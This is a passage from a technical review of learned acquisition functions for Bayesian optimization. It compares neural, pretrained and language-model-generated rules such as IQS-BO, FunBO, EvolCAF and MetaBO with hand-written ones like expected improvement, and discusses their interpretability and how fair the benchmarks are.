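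The researchers measured this on 2,400 sets of results from optimization runs. They fitted a Gaussian process to each set and found the weight w at which the rule "pick the highest μ + wσ" best reproduced the network's choices. The weight fell from 0.56 after 10 results to 0.04 after 100. It fell similarly when they fitted the rule to the truly best candidates, whereas EI's weight declined only slowly. Even with a weight of 0.56, the rule scores candidate A slightly higher than candidate B.

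This exploration is still myopic. The target accounts for the chance that an uncertain setting is the best of the set, but not for how its result could inform later choices. The network also isn't given the number of experiments remaining. The researchers also trained a version to predict each candidate's improvement over the incumbent, which makes it approximate EI. That version explored for too long, and the original beat it in about 85 percent of paired runs.

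### Drawing the optimum's location

A simulator can also supply the location of each function's peak as a label. Sutter, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2025) trained on this label in *Simplifying Bayesian Optimization Via In-Context Direct Optimum Sampling*. Their system, FIBO, needs no candidate set. A transformer summarizes the results so far, and a normalizing flow turns that summary and a random vector into a location. A normalizing flow is a network that reshapes random noise into draws from a complicated distribution. The loss is −log of the probability density that the flow assigns to the true peak. Splitting this loss as in Proposition 1 shows that training moves the flow toward the posterior distribution of the optimum's location.

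Drawing one location from that distribution is Thompson sampling without the usual search for the peak of a sampled curve. An ideal FIBO choosing between A and B would therefore sometimes pick B, whereas *IQS-BO*, given the same probabilities, never would, because it always picks the option with the highest probability.

The random draws let FIBO propose many experiments at once with little compute. On simulated chemistry tasks, its final results did not differ significantly from those of a Gaussian process with LogEI, and it proposed experiments more than 35 times faster. A chemist could also plot the flow's density to see where the optimum is likely to be according to the network, but the plot wouldn't show the expected yield there.

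Finding the peak of a random function is itself a hard search, and FIBO's training relies on hill climbing from several starting points to find it. In *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers*, Park, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose the peak first for many of their functions. Their simulator picks a location, builds a smooth hill around it, and adds ripples that fade out near the top. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to produce the peak's location from the results.

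*Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026) trains a similar network, called an action flow, and also uses its samples to measure how much an experiment would reveal about the best action. Widely scattered samples mean that the best action is still uncertain, so the measure is how much the samples' entropy is expected to drop after the experiment. A program can weigh this information against the experiment's expected result, which plain Thompson sampling does not do explicitly.

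### A label that another network computes

The label in *α-PFN* measures information gain as the drop in the entropy of the base network's prediction when that network receives the optimum's location, its value or both. These three options give three versions of entropy search.

Suppose the base network predicts a candidate's result with a standard deviation of 0.6. On one simulated function, the hint reduces this to 0.3, a gain of log 2, or about 0.69. On another function that fits the same data, the optimum is far away and the hint changes nothing, so the gain is 0. If the two cases are equally common, the second network, which gets no hint, should give the candidate the average gain, about 0.35, as its entropy-search score. Ordinary code still has to search for the setting with the highest score.

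*α-PFN* proves a result much like Proposition 1, but it assumes that the base network's predictions are exact. Because they are not, the second network learns to reproduce the base network's errors as if they were correct, and checking a score requires checking both networks.

Hand-written acquisition functions have errors too, and in one respect the learned version is closer to the definition of the entropy-search score. When the length scale is unknown, the standard code draws several plausible length scales, computes a score for each and averages the scores. The average leaves out the value of learning the length scale. The base network in *α-PFN* trains on functions with many length scales, so its predictions already include that uncertainty, and the learned scores can include the value of reducing it.

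In *Amortized Acquisition Optimization for Bayesian Optimization with Variational Mutual Information*, Mirkarimi (2026) trains a network with an explicit information target but no labels. The network learns to propose experiments during the run itself, using only that run's results. It maximizes a surrogate's predicted result plus a weighted estimate of the mutual information between settings and results, which comes from a second network, the critic. Between real experiments, the critic receives the surrogate's predictions in place of measured results. Those predictions are a fixed function of the setting, so their mutual information with it reflects how varied the proposals and predicted results are, rather than how much an experiment would reveal about the real function. Because training uses no simulated function, there is also no right answer to check the estimate against.

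### A readable target and an unreadable approximation

In *IQS-BO* and FIBO, the simulator's code, the label and the loss together define the ideal output for any set of results. People can read all three and object to them, for example because the target does not depend on the size of a gain. The 13 million parameters that approximate this output in *IQS-BO* are as hard to interpret as those of a network trained on rewards. In practice, unlike with MetaBO, someone with enough computing time can work out what the network should have output for a particular candidate and compare that with its actual output.

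The researchers made this comparison on functions from a Gaussian process with three variables, where they could calculate π almost exactly. They used 400 functions for each number of results. They compared the network with a Monte Carlo method that fits a Gaussian process of the right type, draws many joint samples of the candidates' results, and counts how often each candidate is best. With 10 results, the network's divergence from π was 0.13 and the Monte Carlo method's was 0.35. Ten results are too few to estimate a length scale reliably, and the Monte Carlo method relied on a single estimate. With 80 results, the Monte Carlo method was slightly closer to π. After extra training on this kind of function, the network was closer at every number of results, so its remaining error came partly from limited training.

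The approximation is not always this good. Park and colleagues compared their network with ordinary Thompson sampling, using the same Gaussian process prior for both and drawing the test functions from it. The two methods had the same target, so any gap came from the approximation. Both did well with 4 and 8 variables. With 16, the network fell somewhat behind Thompson sampling but still did much better than random search.

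Two networks with the same stated target can also choose different experiments because their training points, the settings at which the simulator computes results, were placed differently. In theory, the placement doesn't affect the posterior that the network should learn. But training is finite, and Park and colleagues found that moving some of the points closer to the peak could significantly improve performance. *α-PFN* likewise imitates the clustering of real runs, because uniformly spread training points appeared to hurt earlier networks on problems with more variables.

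The policy in *IQS-BO* is only partly learned, because short, readable code decides which candidates the network scores. Removing small changes to the best settings from the candidate set made the program do worse than the original in 84 to 88 percent of paired runs. Hand-written scoring rules also did worse, because no scoring method can refine good settings if none of the candidates is close to them.

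### When the network beats a direct estimate of its target

*IQS-BO* reports that its network chose better than a direct Monte Carlo calculation of a probability on ten test problems with three variables, even though the network only approximates that probability. The comparison used 600 situations from optimization runs, each with 512 candidates, and measured how often each method chose the truly best one. The network did so in 26 percent of cases and Monte Carlo with a standard Gaussian process in about 18 percent, while a random pick would be right 0.2 percent of the time. Monte Carlo stopped improving after a few thousand samples, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap. A version of the network that receives the same Gaussian process's predictions as input also chose better than Monte Carlo.

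The two methods estimate the probability of the same event, but under different assumptions about the function. Monte Carlo uses the Gaussian process's posterior. The version of the network that takes the Gaussian process as input was trained on a mixture of 30 percent ordinary Gaussian-process functions and 70 percent functions with uneven length scales, narrow peaks, or flat plateaus with sharp steps. A Gaussian process can fit a sharp step only as noise or as a sign of a very short length scale. The mixture contains functions with real steps, so the correct posterior under the mixture can favor a different candidate. *IQS-BO* attributes the network's advantage to learning when to correct the Gaussian process.

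On this account, the network beats Monte Carlo because its stated target is better, so a hidden objective isn't needed to explain the result. Two other results fit. When Monte Carlo could choose among ten kernels before every experiment, it matched the network's 26 percent, but used about 50 times as much computation per choice. Performance also changed in the expected direction when the researchers changed the simulator, which is the readable part of the system. After training on a narrower simulator, the version with the Gaussian process lost most of its advantage over hand-written rules, beating EI only narrowly on final regret and losing to the upper confidence bound (UCB).

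But this account is incomplete, because Proposition 1 concerns averages over the simulator's functions and so implies little about data that the simulator almost never produces. The Ackley function is rougher than anything in the mixture, but it is among the problems where the network outperformed other methods by the most. Choosing points with the exact posterior under the mixture might also work well there, or the network might be using some regularity that the target doesn't describe.

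Running Monte Carlo under the mixture itself could help to separate these explanations. With few results, a program could draw a huge number of functions from the simulator and give more weight to those that fit the data, though this would be slow. On functions from the simulator, no method can pick the best candidate more often, on average, than one that knows π exactly. On Ackley, a network could outperform the method that knows π exactly, but that success would come from something other than an accurate approximation of the network's stated target.

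A good approximation of an accurate target doesn't guarantee good results either. Park and colleagues trained some networks on functions built to resemble the test problem, varying only the shape and the peak's location. These networks tended to do worse than those trained on generic functions. Park and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the true peaks of such functions, which keeps Thompson sampling under the accurate prior exploring for longer than the number of experiments allows. A less accurate prior makes the program settle for a good local peak, which gives better results in a short run. The target is to draw settings in proportion to their chance of being the optimum, regardless of how many experiments are left.

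## Acquisition functions found as readable code by language models

When a language model writes an acquisition function as code, people can follow every step, which they can't do with the network in *IQS-BO*. But *IQS-BO* states what its network should output, while often nobody has stated what the code should compute.

Aglietti and colleagues built FunBO on an earlier system called FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs for mathematical problems and a second program scores them. FunBO does the same for acquisition functions. The surrogate is still an ordinary Gaussian process, and the finished acquisition function runs without the language model.

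### How FunBO searches

The starting program is expected improvement (EI) in four lines of Python. It receives the surrogate's mean and variance for a list of candidates, the incumbent, and a spare number β, which is set to 1 and which EI doesn't use. It returns the list position of the candidate to test. The search then repeats five steps:

1. Pick two earlier programs and put them in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the heading of a third program labeled as an improved version.
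2. Have the language model write 12 versions of the third program.
3. Discard those that don't run or don't return a number.
4. Use each remaining program in a complete optimization run on every training function, usually with 30 experiments, and score the results.
5. Store the scored programs for later prompts.

FunBO keeps the programs in ten separate populations, so that one early success doesn't crowd out other ideas. It draws both programs in a prompt from the same population, favoring high scores and, among programs with the same score, short ones. Every four hours FunBO empties the five populations whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a program from a surviving population. At the end it takes the top fifth of programs by training score and returns the one that does best on separate validation functions.

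For a minimization problem, a program's score is the average over the training functions of

[1 − (f_found − f*) / (f_start − f*)] + [1 − t/T]

Here f_start is the starting result, f_found the best result of the run, f* the true minimum, T the number of experiments allowed and t the number used to reach the minimum. The first bracket is the share of the initial gap that the run closed. The second is larger when the run reaches the minimum in fewer experiments. If the run never reaches it exactly, t equals T and the second bracket is zero.

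Suppose a function starts at 10 and has its minimum at 0. A run that gets to 0.01 after three experiments and stays there scores 0.999, while a run that first hits the minimum after 29 of 30 experiments scores 1.03, though a chemist would probably prefer the first. A run can hit the minimum exactly because the program chooses from a fixed grid, and for scoring, the minimum is defined as the best point on that grid.

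Each program's score depends on the results of its own choices, as MetaBO's rewards do, so this isn't consequence-invariant training. The search also takes a lot of computation, because scoring each candidate program requires full optimization runs. Each search took 48 hours and used five copies of Codey, an early code-writing model from Google, with 100 processors per copy to score programs.

### Expected improvement with a bonus

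To find a general-purpose rule, Aglietti and colleagues trained FunBO on just three functions of one variable and validated it on a fourth. The winning program has five statements. Rewritten for maximization, with z = (μ − y*)/σ as before, it computes

score = (μ − y* + βσ) Φ(z + β) + σ φ(z + β)

This is EI with the mean μ replaced by μ + βσ, the score that the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule gives a candidate. With β = 1, it is the EI you would get by assuming that the surrogate's mean is one standard deviation too low for every candidate.

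For candidate A (mean 1.1, standard deviation 0.1) and candidate B (0.8 and 0.6), with an incumbent of 1.0, FunBO's rule gives scores of 0.20 and 0.49. It picks B, as EI does, but by a wider margin. If A's mean rises to 1.3, the two rules disagree. EI picks A, by 0.30 to 0.15, while FunBO's rule still picks B, by 0.49 to 0.40. UCB with κ = 1 scores both at 1.4. In the reaction example, where EI picked a temperature 0.89 length scales from the tested one, the bonus increases that distance to about 1.1 length scales.

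*How Bayesian Should Bayesian Optimisation Be?* (2021) cites earlier attempts to make EI explore more by giving more weight to its exploration term. Aglietti and colleagues show the effect of more exploration on a function with many local optima, where EI and UCB got stuck after a few experiments but the new rule kept exploring until it found the global optimum.

Because the rule is a formula, we can also prove things about it without knowing how Codey came up with it. Its slope with respect to σ is φ(z + β) + βΦ(z + β), which is always positive, so more uncertainty always raises a candidate's score. *Efficient Conditioning* (2026), on proposing several experiments at once, has a proposition that requires the score never to fall as σ rises. It notes that EI and UCB meet this condition. FunBO's rule meets it too.

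### Programs without a reason

Other searches produced stranger rules. One trained on 25 functions drawn from a Gaussian process with three variables, and its winner is even shorter than the general rule:

score = [EI / (1 + z²σ)]²

Squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so the rule ranks candidates by EI divided by 1 + z²σ. The divisor grows as the predicted mean gets more standard deviations away from the incumbent, in either direction. For example, a candidate with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is nearly certain to beat the incumbent by about 1. Its EI is 1.0 and its z is 10, so the divisor is 11 and the score is 0.091. Candidate A has an EI of only 0.108, but it ranks higher because its score is 0.098.

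The ranking even depends on the units. If we divide all the results and deviations by 100, the better candidate ranks higher. EI and FunBO's general rule don't have this problem. A Gaussian process rarely predicts such a large and certain gain, so the fault probably had little effect on the program's performance in training.

Aglietti and colleagues then gave this program to FunBO as a starting point and adapted it to the Ackley function, using five shifted and rescaled copies of that function. The resulting program has 13 statements. It multiplies and divides by several expressions in z and σ, adds an exponential constant, and multiplies by the variance squared. Just before choosing a candidate, it sets the scores of the first half of the list to zero, so a candidate in that half can be chosen only if none in the second half scores above zero.

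The list contains 1,000 points spread evenly over the search space, and either half alone covers the whole space more coarsely, so the line doesn't rule out a region. It makes the choice depend on the order in which the program lists the candidates, which carries no information about the experiment. Even so, the rule did better than EI and FSAF on other Ackley functions.

A reader can work out which candidate the program will pick from any list, and can see that the choice depends heavily on σ. It is harder to explain why the program discards half the list. The best points of the five training functions may have been in the second half by luck, or the line that does this may slightly hurt performance while the rest of the program more than makes up for it. FunBO scores only whole programs, so the score can't distinguish between these explanations. Its preference for short programs doesn't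 help much either, because it applies only between programs with the same score and only affects which ones go into later prompts.

Another program, for tuning a machine-learning method called AdaBoost, finds the candidate with the lowest score, overwrites that score with 1, and then picks the candidate whose score is now lowest. It therefore tests the runner-up whenever the runner-up's score is below 1. This rule beat all the others in the AdaBoost comparison.

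### A cost term that points to the optimum

Sometimes the code does reveal why a rule works, and the reason is a flaw in the test. *Evolve Cost-aware Acquisition Functions Using Large Language Models* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looked for rules for choosing between experiments that differ in cost. A common hand-written rule divides EI by the cost. With the original A and B, it would switch from B to A once B cost more than 1.4 times as much as A. Another rule, EI-cool, reduces the influence of cost as the budget runs out.

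Their system, EvolCAF, kept ten functions, each with a description in words, and had GPT-3.5 combine and modify them over 20 generations. The training problems were two standard test functions with ten random starts each. The best function adds three parts:

- a modified EI, multiplied by 1 − m, where m estimates how much information the experiment would give
- −R/eᶜ, where R is the remaining budget and c is the candidate's predicted cost
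- the average distance from the candidates to the nearest tested settings

The second part favors expensive experiments. With 20 units of budget left, its value is −7.4 for a setting that costs 1 and −13.8 for one that costs 0.37. Yao and colleagues see this as a remedy for older rules that avoid expensive regions even when the optimum is there. But in their test problems, a setting costs e⁻ᵈ, where d is its distance from the true optimum. Settings closer to the optimum therefore cost more, so a program that has learned the costs can find the optimum by moving toward more expensive settings.

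The researchers' own results fit this reading. On the two-variable Ackley function with a small budget, the full rule ended 0.43 from the optimum on average, compared with 2.66 for EI. Removing the modified EI increased the gap to 0.64, while removing the cost term increased it to 4.80. All 12 synthetic test problems used the same cost formula.

The rule also did well in tests where the cost was the time needed to train an image classifier. When total training time was limited, it was the best of four rules on two datasets, and EI divided by cost was the best on the third. Longer training often improves a classifier, so high cost may have helped predict good results there too. The same term would waste money in a laboratory where expensive reagents are no better than cheap ones.

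GPT-3.5 described the function as maximizing information gain, which would have misled a reader about the first part. The code multiplies EI by 1 − m, so a larger information gain lowers the score. We can show that this part always falls as σ rises for any candidate predicted to match or beat the incumbent, so it fails the condition that EI, UCB and FunBO's rule all meet.

The printed code also calculates the modified EI with gradient tracking switched off, so the slopes that guide the hill climbers come only from the cost and distance terms. The modified EI can still affect which of the final candidates wins. The code averages the distance term over all the candidates in a batch and adds the same number to each, so this term pushes the hill climbers away from tested settings but can't change the ranking within the batch.

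### From one function to whole algorithms

Later systems let the language model write more of the optimizer. In *LLaMEA-BO* (Li, van Stein and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote complete algorithms, including the starting experiments, the surrogate, the acquisition function and the loop. The prompt contained a generic working optimizer as a template, because early attempts without one failed. Each search generated 100 algorithms and scored them on ten test functions with five variables and 100 experiments. The score measured progress throughout the run, and ties went to the algorithm with fewer lines.

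Li and colleagues left out some functions from the standard collection because their optima tend to lie near the center of the search space. An algorithm could score well on those functions by learning to search near the center, much as EvolCAF's rule could learn to follow the cost. The generated algorithms beat established ones on 19 of the 24 functions in the final tests, which used the full collection with five variables.

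FunBO's general rule has five statements, while the algorithms in *LLaMEA-BO* typically have up to 250 lines. The comparison is a little unfair because FunBO's rule, like EI in BoTorch, relies on human-written code for the surrogate and the loop. But that code is documented and many users have tested it, whereas a reader has to check all of a generated algorithm.

Language models also make more syntax errors when they have to write longer and more varied code, as Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026) note in *Advancing Automated Algorithm Design via Evolutionary Stagewise Design with LLMs*. Their system, EvoStage, splits the work by dividing a run into stages and allowing a different rule in each. After each stage, one model reviews the intermediate results and advises the models that write the code for the next. Lu and colleagues developed the method mainly for laying out computer chips, then applied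 it to acquisition functions, where they report better results than hand-written rules and earlier language-model methods. Each stage's rule can be simple, but a reader has to understand the whole sequence to predict a run.

*LLM-Driven Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Algorithms* (Laskaris, Brasher and colleagues, 2026) extended *LLaMEA-BO* to problems with several goals, such as designing a truss that is both light and stiff. The aim in such problems is to find a set of good compromises. The usual score, hypervolume, measures how much of the range of possible outcomes those compromises improve on. Nine searches with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 900 algorithms, and a separate program tuned each algorithm's settings.

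On 12 synthetic problems, the best algorithm from the nine searches had an average score of 0.811, below the 0.869 of qParEGO, a leading hand-designed method. On three engineering problems it came first, with 0.985 to qParEGO's 0.971. Another generated algorithm scored 0.971 on the synthetic problems and used a sixtieth of qParEGO's computing time. The researchers found this second algorithm while developing the system, outside the nine searches, and kept it because it did so well.

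Laskaris and colleagues call the search "legible to a practitioner rather than a black box" because they could trace each winner's ancestry. The engineering winner, for example, was the last in a line of five programs, and each step was a change an expert could name, such as a faster inner search. Its parts are also familiar: a Gaussian process, EI and a standard way of combining several goals into one number.

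Algorithms built from familiar parts still had faults. The same algorithm fixed its own random seed, so repeated runs gave identical results. This made it look perfectly consistent, and its score could have come from a single lucky run. The researchers noticed and reran it with five different seeds. The algorithm that won on the synthetic problems crashed on problems with few variables because it referred to solutions it had never created. The researchers fixed this with one line of code.

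### Readable code and known reasons

The argument for these methods is that code restores the interpretability that neural acquisition functions lost. Aglietti and colleagues argue that people can compare a discovered function with known ones and investigate why it performs well. Yao and colleagues likewise contrast their explicit formula with network parameters that are hard to interpret. The argument is convincing for FunBO's general rule, because the rule fits on one line and we can say what each term does.

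Unlike hand-written rules, however, most of these programs come without a statement of what they should compute. Researchers could recognize EI's stored zeros as errors because EI has one. For the Ackley program, we have only the code and its benchmark score. Ignoring half of the candidates looks like a bug, but it violates no specification. A description from the language model can't serve as the specification, since the model may describe something other than what it wrote, as GPT-3.5 did.

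The benchmark score is a weak substitute for a derivation, because it covers only the problems in the benchmark. Which function a search finds also depends a lot on chance. Aglietti and colleagues report that the quality of the discovered functions varied widely between searches, and that they needed several searches to find one that worked across different kinds of objective functions. If the search reliably uncovered a principle behind the general rule, we would expect repeated searches to find that rule more often.

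The language model is opaque, and nobody can find out from it the real reason it wrote a line. This is less of a problem because the finished program doesn't call the model, so everything the program will do is in its code and the libraries it uses. People also accept a human programmer's code after reading and testing it, even though they can't inspect the programmer's thoughts. Longer programs are harder to check, because a faulty or unwanted line is easier to miss among 250 lines than among five.

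Defenders can also reply that people can find reasons for the code later. Someone can delete the line that drops half the candidates, rerun the tests and see whether it mattered. Yao and colleagues tested their function this way, removing each part in turn, and the result, together with the cost formula, points to a likely explanation for its success. Readers can remove a term that turns out to have no use, and if they find a good argument for a formula, they can write it down as the specification for future versions. People can run the same tests on the inputs and outputs of a network like MetaBO's, but they can't expect a single weight to have a purpose of its own.

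## Do learned rules outperform hand-written ones?

A program with a learned rule can win a benchmark because it has a better surrogate, a better list of candidates, luckier starting results or more experiments, even if the rule itself contributes little. A fair test keeps all four the same and changes only the rule.

Results in *IQS-BO* show that much of its network's lead over a standard BoTorch program came from the few lines of ordinary code that draw the network's candidates, which include small changes to the best settings so far. The BoTorch program searches the whole space for the maximum of a version of LogEI. One version of the network, which takes a Gaussian process's predictions as input, reached a lower final regret than this program in 79 percent of paired runs. But hand-written rules also beat the BoTorch program in most runs when they were given the network's candidate lists.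 This was true of expected improvement (EI), probability of improvement (PI), the upper confidence bound (UCB) and Thompson sampling, and UCB won about as often as the network.

### Changing only the score

The main test in *IQS-BO* removes this advantage. It compares the network with six hand-written rules: EI, PI, UCB, Thompson sampling, the knowledge gradient and max-value entropy search. The network and the six rules all used the same kind of Gaussian process, drew candidates in the same way and proposed two experiments per round. The test covers ten problems with three variables, including standard test functions and emulators of real experiments on fullerenes and color mixing. Each problem had 90 random starts, with 10, 20 or 40 starting results.

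The network ended with lower regret than each rule in 61 to 79 percent of paired runs, except that UCB tied with it when runs began with 10 or 20 results. The comparison favored UCB, because the researchers chose its exploration weight κ after seeing how the runs turned out, which no laboratory can do. The network's regret averaged over the whole run was lower than every rule's when runs began with 20 or 40 results, and close to that of EI and UCB when they began with 10.

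A win rate of 61 percent means the hand-written rule would have done better in almost four campaigns out of ten. It also doesn't measure the size of the gain.

The test was unequal too, because the hand-written rules relied only on the Gaussian process, while the network had also trained on functions that a Gaussian process models poorly. Without that wider training, the network lost most of its lead and did worse than EI on average regret. This is good evidence that a network trained on a wider range of functions can correct a Gaussian process's mistakes, but much weaker evidence that EI and UCB make poor use of a Gaussian process that suits the problem.

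Wider training isn't enough, though. When the researchers trained a surrogate-free network to approximate EI, it only matched the BoTorch program and did much worse than the original network, so the choice of target clearly mattered. The original target ignores the size of a gain, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the better result, because PI ignores it too and lost to the original network in the main test.

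### From three variables to two hundred

*IQS-BO* also compares whole programs. These comparisons are less informative about the rule but closer to the choice a user faces.

On the problems with three variables, the network without a surrogate beat the BoTorch program in 77 to 80 percent of paired runs. With four variables the Gaussian process did better, partly because two of the five problems suited it. One consisted of functions drawn from a Gaussian process, and the other was a smooth chemical reaction whose best setting lies in a corner of the allowed range. The BoTorch program's hill climber can reach that corner exactly, but the network can choose it only if it is in the candidate list. The BoTorch program also led on the three-variable Rosenbrock function, a smooth curved valley.

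Small starting sets also helped the Gaussian process. The researchers ranked nine methods on the four-variable problems with 10 starting results, using networks trained only on Gaussian-process-like functions. The BoTorch program had the best average final rank, 3.5, against 4.2 for the best version of the network. When the networks were trained on the wider range of functions, the version that takes a Gaussian process as input moved ahead, with an average rank of 3.4 against 3.8 for BoTorch.

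The largest tests used ten problems with 20 to 200 variables. Each run had 700 experiments, including 200 starting results. The table gives each program's average rank among the seven tested and its average final regret. Lower is better for both.

| Variables | Network alone | Network with TabPFN | EI with TabPFN | LogEI with a Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.83; 0.112 | 2.09; 0.102 | 3.43; 0.092 | 4.87; 0.222 |
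| 50 | 1.96; 0.159 | 2.39; 0.164 | 3.44; 0.147 | 4.36; 0.254 |
| 100 | 2.68; 0.195 | 2.62; 0.192 | 3.34; 0.182 | 3.81; 0.266 |
| 200 | 2.96; 0.229 | 2.89; 0.222 | 3.54; 0.227 | 3.50; 0.264 |

The network ranks best, but EI with TabPFN has the lowest average regret on problems with up to 100 variables. The two measures disagree because of one function, Michalewicz, on which EI with TabPFN did best at every size. With only ten problems, one large difference can change the average while barely affecting the ranks.

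The last two columns both use a form of EI. At 20 variables, moving from the Gaussian process to TabPFN cut the average regret from 0.222 to 0.092, though part of that drop may come from a change in how candidates were found. Keeping TabPFN but replacing EI with the learned rule raised the regret slightly, to 0.102. On these problems, a user would have gained far more from a learned surrogate than from a learned rule.

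The learned rule has a clearer advantage when a laboratory runs many experiments at once. On seven of the three-variable problems, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the best starting result and the optimum each program had closed after 200 experiments. As batches grew from 10 to 50, the BoTorch program's share fell from 0.87 to 0.80, while the network's stayed above 0.9. The researchers had trained the network for each batch size, and it had learned to spread its picks. A network trained for batches of two but used for batches of 50 closed only 0.44 of the gap.

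### What faster choices are worth

The network without a surrogate is also fast. In one test with three variables, it proposed two experiments in 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.23 seconds for the BoTorch program. The version with a Gaussian process still has to fit that process in every round.

Speed ratios depend heavily on how researchers set up the slower method. Meindl and colleagues report that ZeroShotOpt needed 0.37 seconds per experiment on two-variable problems, against 30.6 seconds for a Gaussian process with LogEI. That baseline took over 100 times as long as the one in *IQS-BO*, although both ran in BoTorch. The software versions, settings and machines differed, so neither ratio applies to learned rules in general. Learned rules can also be slower. MetaBO took 0.6 seconds of computing time for a run of 30 experiments on a two-variable function, while EI took 0.13 seconds.

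This matters when the experiment is a quick simulation or when a service handles thousands of problems a day, but not for the dye robot, which makes a mixture about every five minutes.

### MetaBO and FunBO

The earlier evidence for learned rules came from problems that resemble the training tasks. Volpp and colleagues trained MetaBO on a simulated pendulum and tested it on the real one, averaging results over ten runs. MetaBO consistently took fewer than ten trials to find a controller that kept the pendulum upright, while EI did not reliably find one within 25.

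EI had no data from earlier pendulums, so a fairer comparison is with the transfer acquisition function (TAF), a hand-designed rule that adds predictions from earlier tasks to EI. TAF had data from 100 simulated pendulums and also failed to find a stable controller reliably within 25 trials. The full version of MetaBO could train on any number of simulated pendulums, which TAF cannot do because it stores a separate Gaussian process for each one. This is a practical advantage of a network, but it means the two methods did not learn from equal amounts of data.

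In a second test, MetaBO and TAF had the same data. The task was to tune two machine-learning methods, support vector machines and AdaBoost. Volpp and colleagues had recorded results for 50 datasets. They gave MetaBO and TAF the results for 35 and tested on the other 15, where MetaBO beat both TAF and EI.

Aglietti and colleagues tested FunBO's general rule on less familiar problems. They trained and validated it only on functions of one variable, then tested it on nine unseen functions of one to six variables. They found that it converged quickly and accurately on these, and it did well again on 50 shifted and rescaled copies of each. On the two machine-learning tasks, it beat the general-purpose rules but was slightly worse than MetaBO. The rule that FunBO found specifically for AdaBoost did best on that task, but its rule for support vector machines only did about as well as the others.

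Both teams fitted the Gaussian process's length scale and other settings in advance, using the test functions. Every method therefore gets the same well-tuned surrogate, which isolates the effect of the rule. But a chemist with one reaction result can't tune the surrogate this way, and a different length scale can reverse EI's choice. The rule that does best in these tests may not do best with a poorly tuned surrogate. *IQS-BO* is more realistic because it re-estimates the Gaussian process's settings in each round.

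### Two accounts of MetaBO against EI

The comparisons so far come from people who built one of the competing methods. Aglietti and colleagues reran MetaBO with its original code, which provides something like a second opinion, and their results differ from its inventors' on one kind of problem.

Volpp and colleagues report that MetaBO did at least as well as EI at optimizing random three-variable functions drawn from a Gaussian process with length scales between 0.05 and 0.5. These functions have no common structure beyond their smoothness. In the rerun, FunBO's rule matched EI and outperformed MetaBO, so MetaBO did worse than EI.

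| | Volpp and colleagues | Aglietti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the highest score | Grid of 2,000 points, then finer grids around the best five | Fixed grid of 1,728 points |
| First experiment | Center of the space for EI, free choice for MetaBO | Worst point on the grid for every method |
| Summary of 100 test functions | Median regret | Average of rescaled regrets |

The first experiment is unlikely to be the cause. MetaBO chooses its first setting freely, but for these functions its network doesn't receive the location, and before any data arrive every setting has the same predicted mean and standard deviation. Its first choice is therefore arbitrary and has no obvious advantage over EI's start at the center.

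The fixed grid makes the test less sensitive. With 1,728 points in three variables, the typical spacing is about 0.083. At the shortest length scale, two points that far apart have a correlation of only 0.25, so evaluating one point reveals little about even its neighbors. No rule can then use nearby results to climb a narrow peak. But this limits EI as well as MetaBO, and it's unclear why it would hurt MetaBO more.

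The same runs could rank two methods differently depending on whether the median or the average is used. Suppose one method finds the optimum in 90 of 100 runs and ends the other ten with a regret of 0.5, while another always ends with a regret of 0.02. The first method has the better median, 0 against 0.02, but the worse average, 0.05 against 0.02. If MetaBO usually does well but sometimes fails badly, both teams could be right.

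MetaBO may also have trained on fewer functions than in its full version, which draws a new one for each training run. Aglietti and colleagues gave FunBO 25 random functions for this task. In their other comparisons they gave MetaBO the same training functions as FunBO, and if they did so here, it had only 25 examples to learn a general rule from. FunBO's search starts from EI, so it needs little data to match EI, whereas MetaBO's network has to learn even the basics from rewards. Volpp and colleagues had found that a few tasks were enough for a simple two-variable function, but that the pendulum needed many more.

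The last two explanations seem the most likely. Reporting both the median and the average for the same runs would test one of them, and retraining MetaBO on more functions would test the other. MetaBO still did well on the machine-learning tasks, where there was structure to learn, so the rerun doesn't suggest that the method is broken.

### Pretrained optimizers against their teachers

ZeroShotOpt learned from 12 versions of Bayesian optimization. To test whether it beats them, Meindl and colleagues allowed each method 50 experiments per run, including 10 random ones, and measured how much of the initial gap to the optimum it closed.

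| | Gaussian-process functions | Standard test functions | Machine-learning tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroShotOpt | 0.647 | 0.881 | 0.885 |
| LogEI | 0.629 | 0.878 | 0.900 |
| EI | 0.604 | 0.878 | 0.866 |
| Joint entropy search | 0.518 | 0.804 | 0.915 |

All the hand-written rules in the table use the same type of kernel. ZeroShotOpt came first on functions like those in its training, and its lead over plain EI was more than twice its lead over LogEI. On the standard functions it was level with LogEI, since the gap of 0.003 is no larger than the variation between repeats. On real tuning tasks it ranked seventh of 16 methods. Additional training on runs from the same benchmark's training tasks raised its score to 0.913 and moved it to second place, but also gave it information about those tasks that the hand-written rules lacked.

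Joint entropy search, a variant of entropy search that accounts for the optimum's location and value together, ranked near the bottom on synthetic functions but first on real tuning tasks. A reader who saw only the paper's synthetic results would have dismissed it.

The BBO-Pile models only imitate the original optimizers, and Klein and colleagues write that outperforming them would require further training. They also tested the models on a family of forecasting problems absent from the training data. The models followed the optimizers less closely on these problems but got comparable results.

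POLAR beat EI in a comparison that was closer to a controlled test, because both used the same pretrained model. But as with MetaBO, POLAR's choosing network was trained on related tasks and EI was not. Huang and colleagues also report that POLAR outperformed other learned policies with up to 100 times fewer training samples for each task.

### Functions unlike the training functions

Every optimizer makes assumptions about the function, and a Gaussian process with a bad length scale can fail too. The assumptions of learned rules may be harder to see, so a user may not notice when a problem violates them.

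Volpp and colleagues tested MetaBO on pendulums outside its training range. It did better on heavy, long pendulums than on light, short ones, where it failed. They suggest that making a pendulum lighter and shorter changes the landscape of controller settings more than making it heavier and longer does. The test included only the neural rule, so we can't tell whether EI would have done better.

One practical answer is to make the training range wide enough. An engineer can measure a pendulum and simulate every version that the measurement error allows, but a chemist working on a new reaction usually has no such range to simulate.

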